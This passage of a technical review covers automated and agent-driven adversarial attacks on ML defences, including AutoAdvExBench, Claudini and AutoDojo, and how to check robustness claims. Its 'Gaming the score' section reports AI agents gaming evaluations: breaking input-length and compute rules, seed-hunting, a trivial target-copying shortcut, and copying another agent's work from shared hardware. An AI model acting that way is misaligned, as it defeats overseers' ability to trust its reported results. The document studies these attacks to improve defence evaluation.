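$$x' + s\Big(d + \frac{d}{m}\Big) + s\Big(n + \frac{s\,n}{m}\Big), \qquad d = x - x', \quad m = \max(\lVert d\rVert_2, \lVert n\rVert_2),$$

where $s$ is the step size, initially 0.001. Guo and colleagues credit the extra normalised terms with making the search efficient, but those terms do very little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, and $d$ is almost always shorter. The term $d/m$ therefore adds about 2% to the step towards the original, and the last term adds even less to the noise. What remains is roughly $x' + s(d + n)$, a small step towards the original plus a little noise, which is close to the simplest rule that could work in this loop.

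Even so, it did well on 1,000 test images. The table gives the average distance from the original, followed by the success rate, the share of images with a distance below 0.5.

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1.91; 14.7% | 1.09; 26.2% | 0.45; 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05; 9.2% | 1.28; 16.1% | 0.90; 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA | 1.52; 0.0% | 0.62; 0.5% | 0.34; 80.3% |

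At 5,000 queries, L-AutoDA's attack has the smallest average distance but the lowest success rate. Its distances cluster around 0.62, so nearly all exceed the 0.5 threshold for success. The Boundary attack's distances vary much more, and about a quarter are already below the threshold. L-AutoDA's search scored each candidate by its average distance on eight images after 8,000 queries, which did not reward early success. An evaluator with a budget of 5,000 queries would do better with the Boundary attack.

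It is unclear whether the language model improved on AutoDA's random search, because Guo and colleagues did not test AutoDA's attacks or Sign-OPT. In their tests, HopSkipJump also did worse than the older Boundary attack at every budget, which is surprising because Fu and colleagues had treated HopSkipJump as one of the two strongest expert designs.

Both tools searched for a better general rule on an ordinary classifier, not for an attack on a particular defence. The attack program around that rule was already written and working. An adaptive attack also requires someone to read the defence's code, get it running and work out why existing attacks fail.

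### AutoAdvExBench: agents against published defences

AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether language-model agents can do that whole job. They filtered 612,495 preprints down to 211 papers that clearly described a defence and came with code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from the 46 papers whose code did run. It also includes 24 teaching versions from a self-study course, which reimplement published defences in code that is easy to analyse.

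An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the bound. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. Language models did badly when simply asked for an attack. They broke nothing, even with eight attempts per defence, and at most three defences when they could run their code and fix errors 30 times. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four stages:

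1. Write a forward pass that takes an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make it differentiable, which may require a replacement for an operation that blocks gradients.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model got through each stage in the March 2025 version of the paper. The last column gives average robust accuracy, which would be 85.8% if the agent returned the images unchanged.

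| Model | Forward pass | Gradients | FGSM | PGD | Average robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5 |

The strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 40 defences, and on 20 of those it never got the model running in the required form. Often the defence altered its input in ordinary Python code, which the agent could not convert into operations on arrays of numbers. For some randomised defences, the agent had a correct forward pass but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly.

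The agent failed on nine more defences at the second stage, almost always because of a component with no obvious differentiable version. It failed on another nine at the third stage because the gradients were nonzero but useless. In one failed attempt at BPDA, the agent wrapped the operation that blocked gradients in code whose "gradient" was just the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients and PGD stalled, the agent never found the right fix.

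Models designed to reason at length generally did worse than the others. Having o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work and offer advice after every five actions also lowered the success rate. Access to the defence's paper or to a published attack on the same defence did not help. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run.

### Why the teaching versions were easier

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. These exercises contain real weaknesses from published defences, so much of the difference in results between them and research projects probably comes from the code. In a research project, the weakness may be hidden among a thousand unrelated lines.

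No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Without those 16, the strongest agent's success rate on real defences would rise from 22% to 31%.

Some of the real defences also work, at least partly, which the benchmark's definition of "broken" does not account for. Four adversarially trained models had 85–89% accuracy on unaltered images and 57–62% under the best agent attack on each. Good adversarial training typically gives roughly that much robustness, so even a perfect attack might not push them below half. The success rate therefore understates the share of breakable defences that the agents broke.

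Other results were clear failures. The best agent lowered the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' detector only from 49.1% to 36.4%, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%. On k-winners-take-all, the outcome depended heavily on the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced accuracy to 2.0%, but the same model with advice from o3-mini left it at 58.4%.

Carlini and colleagues did not run A³ on the benchmark, but language-model agents and A³ could complement each other. The strongest agent wrote a working forward pass for 31 defences and broke only 11 of them. Square Attack needs only a forward pass, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks can break many defences. An agent could therefore get the model running, and a search like A³ could then attack it.

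### Later scores on the benchmark

Carlini and colleagues reported higher scores in the version of the paper published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching versions. Pooling the successes of every agent in the March version gives 27% and 83%, so most of the improvement was on real code. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the teaching versions they scored 79% and 75%, so a test made up only of teaching exercises would have missed most of the difference between them.

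The benchmark's latest published scores date from that version. The project's public log viewer, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so current ones could probably score higher than 37%.

### Claudini: agents against a tuner

*Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and since revised, gives more recent evidence, but for attacks on language models. Its main benchmark is a pure optimisation problem. An attack with full access to a model must find 15 input tokens (words or pieces of words) that make the model output a target of ten random tokens. Because the target is random, an attack can't take advantage of its meaning. The loss, which the attack tries to minimise, is

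$$L = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log p(t_i \mid \text{input},\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th target token. A loss of 1.41 means that the model gives each target token a probability of about 24% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.12 means about 89%.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the optimiser that searches for the input tokens, rather than choosing the tokens itself. In each round it reads the code and results of 33 existing attacks and of its own earlier attempts, writes a new optimiser, runs it on five targets and uses the loss to decide what to try next. It ran about 100 experiments, moving through three models in turn.

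For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a Bayesian search tool, to tune each of the 25 best existing attacks for 100 trials. The Tree-structured Parzen search in A³ is also a Bayesian method. The best of the 2,500 Optuna trials reached a loss of 1.41. The agent beat that by its sixth experiment and eventually reached 0.12.

The tuner also overfitted. Its loss on the five training targets kept falling while its loss on new targets stalled, and the best tuned attack had a loss of 1.41 on the training targets and 2.24 on new ones. The loss of the agent's best attack more than doubled, from 0.12 to about 0.27, but a loss of 0.27 still gives each target token a probability of about 76%.

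This contrast arises partly because the tuner scored its trials on only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agent had to make progress on three. Tuning ADC, an existing attack, lowered the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on all four other test models. Scoring trials on several models might have prevented this.

Results also vary widely between models, which the average does not show. The table gives losses on new targets. Its last row uses the best existing attack for each model, tuned or untuned, chosen after seeing the results.

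| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best (version 82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Best tuned attack (I-GCG) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Best existing attack for each model | 2.24 | 3.05 | 2.44 | 0.27 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

The agent's attack is far ahead on Qwen and on Llama-3, which the agent did not use in its search. On Llama-2 it is worse than several untuned existing attacks, even though the agent ran 44 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, untuned ADC does much better than the agent's attack. Picking the best existing attack for each model would give an average of 2.00, not far behind the agent's 1.85.

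### What the agents drew on

Both agents did much worse without the full library of existing attacks. When it contained only GCG, the standard attack of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6's loss on Qwen's training targets rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both still had internet access. Claude used it to find another published attack and downloaded a small extra model that the attack needed, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept tuning GCG.

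Both agents did worse without the library than a conventional tuner did with it. As with A³, the library of known attacks seems to matter at least as much as how well the search uses it.

With the full library, the agents mostly combined and tuned the methods it contained. Of the 124 versions logged for Claude's run on random targets, at least 87 only changed numerical settings. Claude produced the best version by merging two earlier ones, both built on ADC, and tuning the result through dozens of variants. It also tried structural changes that failed badly, with losses above 10. Its newest ideas were ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as randomly changing some tokens after a long period without improvement. The lowest loss these reached was 0.37, much worse than the record.

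Kimi K2.6, a third agent, independently arrived at essentially the same algorithm as one of Claude's best versions, with different settings. This suggests the algorithm is an obvious combination for anyone with this library. The researchers suspect that their set-up made original work less likely because an agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would test partial ideas and look at why they failed.

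The merging still goes further than A³, which can run two attacks one after the other but cannot combine the update rule from one and the gradient scaling from another into a single optimiser.

*Claudini*'s agents also avoided most of the work that the agents on AutoAdvExBench had failed at. They started with a running model, usable gradients and 33 working attacks, so they could spend all their time on improvements. They were also newer models, so comparing the two benchmarks can't separate the effect of better agents from that of an easier starting point.

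Agent-designed attacks also outperformed existing ones on two more realistic tests, against a model that screens messages for harmful content and a model trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers propose agent search as a minimum test for new defences. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits an attack program and the system keeps or reverts each edit according to its score. In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against many of the ten prompt-injection defences tested, but some defences still gave real protection, especially those that rely on the design of the surrounding system.

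### Gaming the score

A³ can overfit to the images it searches on, but it can't change the rules of the test, because its grammar only lets it choose among permitted attacks and settings. Agents that write code have more freedom, and in *Claudini* they sometimes used it to improve the score without improving the attack.

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut on the random-token benchmark within eight attempts. The attack controls 15 input tokens and the target has only ten, so the agent wrote an optimiser that starts with the target in the input. Its loss was 0.09 on the training targets and 0.04 on new ones, the lowest test loss of any agent. Testing on new targets could not expose the shortcut, because it works for every target. The researchers excluded this optimiser and told the agent not to use the trick. On the prompt-injection task, the excluded optimiser did worse than the best tuned attack.

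In a different experiment, against the message-screening model, Claude ran out of real improvements at around version 95 and started gaming the experiment. It made the input longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and got around the limit on computation by starting each run from the best result of the previous one. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the gains did not carry over to new cases. The experiment continued to version 189, so about half of its versions were variants like these.

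Another agent, GPT-5.5, was working without the library when it noticed that a Claude run was using the same graphics cards. It looked up Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them, which would have undermined a test of what an agent can do without prior attacks. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from a point before the copying.

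## Checking and reporting a robustness figure obtained by search

Suppose a model has a measured robust accuracy of 57% on 1,000 test images after a search for attacks. The model misclassifies 430 of the images, either unaltered or after an allowed change, so its true robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is at most 57%. This upper limit holds even if the search was poor, as long as every altered image counted as an error stays within the perturbation bound, has valid pixel values and fools the unmodified model.

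The robustness figure is too high if a faulty attack misses adversarial examples, and it can be too low if faulty scoring counts images that break the rules as successful attacks. Evaluators can pool valid results from different attacks and runs, as AutoAttack does.

The 570 surviving images are not proven robust, since another attack may still break them. The limit also applies only to the images tested. For new images of the same kind, sampling error adds about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 test images, and about 10 points with 100.

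Certification gives a lower limit on robustness. A certificate proves that no allowed change to a particular image causes an error, so if certificates cover 40% of the images and the best attack leaves 57% correctly classified, the true figure lies between those two numbers. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that a proof covers only the specific images checked and usually requires a network designed for it. Verification software can also have errors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

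### How a search can mislead

The library may lack the block needed to break a particular defence. The search then tends to settle on several versions of one attack, which all fail on much the same images. An attack from outside the library can reveal this gap. Carlini and colleagues suggest making adversarial examples on a similar model, such as the undefended one that the designers started from, and testing them on the defended model.

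A time limit can exclude the attack that works, as it did on k-winners-take-all, where a longer limit cut measured robust accuracy from 63.56% to 17.70%. Counting the timed-out trials for each base attack shows which attacks were not tested adequately. Yao and colleagues found that even some trials of one-step FGSM, a fast attack, timed out because the search could repeat it so many times.

Choosing the best of many attacks by testing them on a few images favours attacks that happen to do well on those images. Suppose 64 attacks each break exactly half of all images. If each were scored on its own random sample of 100, the best score would be about 62%. A³ scores all its trials on the same 100 images, so their scores rise and fall together and the best score is inflated less. The inflation shows up as a drop from an attack's score in the search to its score on fresh images.

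*Claudini*'s experiment on a model that screens messages for harmful content is an extreme case, because the search used a single harmful request. Of the five attacks compared, the existing attack TAO had the lowest loss on that request, 0.01, but also the lowest success rate on 40 new requests, 30%. An attack written by the agent had the highest loss on the original request, 0.30, but succeeded on 75% of the new ones.

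Repeated searches also give different results. Yao and colleagues say that the standard deviation across three runs of A³ was below 0.2 points, but their table shows three exceptions among 14 models: 0.28 for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, 0.25 for k-winners-take-all and 0.53 for its adversarially trained version. Elsewhere, they mention a variation of about 1.5 points for that last model. They always published the third run, which was the weakest for this model (63.56%, against 62.31% for the best). They give no spread for the two models with random rotation.

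The three runs on the random-transformation defence differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of that gap probably comes from the search finding different attacks. Averaging ten evaluations of each of 10,000 images limits the standard error from the defence's own randomness to at most 0.16 points.

When a defence includes a detector, it is important to count the altered images that fool the classifier but are then rejected. If there are many, the attack is optimising the wrong objective. A³'s attacks all ignore the detector. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and they consider resisting such an attacker a bare minimum.

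Comparing a search only with an untuned baseline can exaggerate how much the search helped. Tuning alone can make PGD much stronger, so ordinary tuning could account for a gain over default PGD. *AutoDojo* makes a fairer comparison by giving four rival attacks the same number of queries as its own.

### Checks in order

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist in 2019 and described its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Four checks matter most for an attack found by search.

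The first check is to raise the perturbation bound. Robust accuracy should never rise as $\epsilon$ grows, and it should eventually reach zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who has $\epsilon = 0.5$ can turn every image into the same plain grey. A model without random components gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. At $\epsilon = 1$, as in the ballot-paper tests, no model can be robust. If accuracy stays high at these bounds, the attack is broken and its result at $8/255$ is weak evidence of robustness.

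The next check is to double the number of steps. If the attack keeps its best image, extra steps cannot weaken it, so a rise in robust accuracy points to a fault in the code or to random variation. A clear fall means that the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. A³ limits Square Attack to 8,000 queries per run, so this check can require a budget outside the search space. The search itself can be checked in the same way, by rerunning it with more trials or a longer sequence.

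The next check compares gradient-free attacks with gradient attacks, image by image. The gradient-free attack should break very few images that the gradient attacks don't. If a searched sequence starts with a gradient-free attack, that is an early hint that gradient attacks may be overstating robustness. A³ put one first in three of its 25 searches, all on defences where gradient attacks had greatly overstated robustness. RobustBench's warning flag uses a similar comparison, between Square Attack and the gradient attacks. Passing this check is weak evidence for randomised models, because gradient-free attacks tend to do badly on them too.

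Finally, a separate program should load the original model, score the saved images and check that they stay within the bound. Agents that write their own code have gamed their scores, so they should not be able to edit this program. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language-model defences and verified every successful attack by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

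The final score should also come from images that the search did not use, because reusing the search images makes the attack look stronger than it would be on new ones. The upper limit is still valid for the search images themselves, since a real attacker may tailor an attack to each image.

### Indicators of attack failure

These checks can show that something is wrong without showing what. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six causes of failure into measurements that a program can make:

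- *Unavailable gradients:* the gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error. The remedy is BPDA or a numerically stable loss.
- *Unstable predictions:* the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image. Averaging over such points helps.
- *Silent success:* the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one. It should save the best image instead.
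- *Incomplete optimisation:* the best loss was still improving in the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range. The attack needs more steps or larger ones.
- *Transfer failure:* the altered image fools the surrogate but not the real model. The attack needs a surrogate or loss that reflects the whole defence.
- *Unconstrained attack failure:* the attack fails even with no bound on the change. It probably needs a different loss.

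Before running the full attack, the evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images. It checks for the other failures afterwards. Pintor and colleagues consider the remedies for the last two failures hard to automate. A search over surrogates and losses, as in A³, could partly automate them.

They found silent success in the versions of PGD in four popular attack libraries, including Foolbox. A³ takes its PGD from Foolbox, so it may have thrown away some valid adversarial examples.

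Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators by re-examining seven defences on 100 images each and repairing the attacks accordingly. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The APGD column gives the lower of two results, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack | Failures in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure |
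| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 28 | 9 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
| Hu and colleagues' detector (one part) | 77 | 3 | 1 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |
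| JPEG with reverse sigmoid | 74 | 51 | 1 | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 3 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure |

On four of the seven defenses, running APGD with both losses gave a result within two images of the repaired attack's. The diagnosis made a large difference on the other three, where randomness or a non-differentiable layer defeated APGD. On k-winners-take-all, two indicators remained active after the repair, correctly signaling that some of the nine surviving images might still be vulnerable.

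Neither an undefended model nor an adversarially trained one with 48% robust accuracy triggered any indicator, which is reassuring. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because earlier work had already found faults in those defences' evaluations, so the results show that the indicators recognise known kinds of failure.

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six published robust models, and on all six it failed on some images even with no bound on the perturbation. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but the indicator does not measure how large the error is. One of the six, Stutz and colleagues' detector defence, had 90% robust accuracy in this test and 26.87% under A³'s longest sequence. On another, which Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images, AutoAttack and A³ agree to within 0.02 points. The absence of a warning does not prove that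 an evaluation is reliable either. As Pintor and colleagues say, their method is like software testing and finds only the faults it tests for.

### Agent search as a minimum test

*Claudini* argues that an automated search by agents should become "the minimum bar" for evaluating a defence. The best argument for this is that fixed tests still badly overstate how well defences work. Nasr and colleagues studied twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it should refuse. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

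The table compares the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences. Here a higher figure means a stronger attack. The models and tasks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | 2 | 96 | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | *AutoDojo* |
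| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | *AutoDojo* |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | *AutoDojo* |

Results for PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, show that an adaptive figure also depends on the attacker. Its 28.0% came from a search that ran for only six rounds, with no feedback except whether each attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker the filter's confidence scores and reached 71%, though in a different setting.

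The adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* sometimes did worse than the fixed one, because *AutoDojo* requires every new attack to differ from the ones it started with. An evaluator should report whichever attack did better. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a near-zero rate on that model is almost no evidence that a defence works. Running the attack on an undefended model first would reveal this problem.

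Some defences do withstand automated attacks. *APEX* (2026) describes one that works out which actions the user's request permits before the agent reads any untrusted text, then blocks all other actions. The paper reports tests against three adaptive attacks, including AutoDojo's, each on a different set of cases. The attack success rate was 0% both before and after adaptation.

Those attacks raised the success rate by 22 to 45 percentage points against undefended agents and by 2 to 27 against the competing defences. Since they were not generally weak, the zeros are more informative than they would be alone. However, the percentages imply that one of the three tests had only 44 cases, and zero successes in 44 is compatible with a true success rate of over 6% for that attack. The developers tested the defence themselves and report no attempts by people to break it.

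Human attackers can succeed where automated search fails. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best efforts of over 500 people. Nasr and colleagues conclude that surviving automated attacks is necessary for a robustness claim but not sufficient, and warn against designing defences to beat a particular automated attack.

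The 2026 proposal to require this test seems reasonable, because a defence that an agent breaks within the threat model is not robust, whatever its other results. How much a pass shows depends on how good the agent is at breaking defences. The best agents on AutoAdvExBench in 2025 broke well under half of the real defences, so a pass that year meant little, and today's agents would set a harder test. *Claudini*'s results also depended heavily on the library of existing attacks, and two independent runs against the message-screening model produced quite different attacks, with success rates of 75% and 80%. Developers should therefore report the agent, library and budget with any pass, and repeat the test when better agents appear. They should also keep using a fixed suite of attacks, because an agent's search is much harder to reproduce exactly.

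### A worked report

This example uses Yao and colleagues' results for the defence from 2018 that randomly transforms its inputs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Robust accuracy is at most about 12.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set (10,000 images) at $\epsilon = 4/255$ |
| Threat model | Full access to the implementation, but not to the training data or algorithm |
| Scoring | Original model, mean of ten evaluations |
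| Search space | Eight base attacks, 27 loss variants, layer removal and three BPDA stand-ins; at most 40 random draws per gradient for PGD and APGD, and 200 for FGSM |
| Budget | Three rounds of 64 trials, starting with 100 images; 0.5 seconds per image and attack |
| Attack found | APGD with the margin loss on probabilities, twice, then PGD with a targeted DLR loss |
| Search cost | 99 minutes on one graphics card, plus 17 minutes to run the attack |
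| Baseline | AutoAttack's version for randomised defences: 22.3% in 19 minutes |
| Repeat runs | 12.73%, 12.74%, 12.14% |
| Remaining gaps | No published results at larger bounds or with doubled steps; short time limit; search images included in the final score |

A full report would add the model's accuracy on unaltered images, because a defence can increase robustness while lowering that accuracy. It would also include every attack setting, the code and the altered images, so that others can score the images again.

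The entry for remaining gaps should also mention that tuned PGD left this defence with 8.4% robustness in Yao and colleagues' smaller experiment. If they scored both experiments in the same way, 8.4% is the upper limit, and all three runs of the main search missed a better attack that could be built from its own library. In that case, the runs' close agreement was no evidence that the search had finished. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack left this kind of defence with no robust images out of 100, although at twice the bound. Before publishing either figure, an evaluator should repeat the search with a longer time limit and more random draws per gradient.
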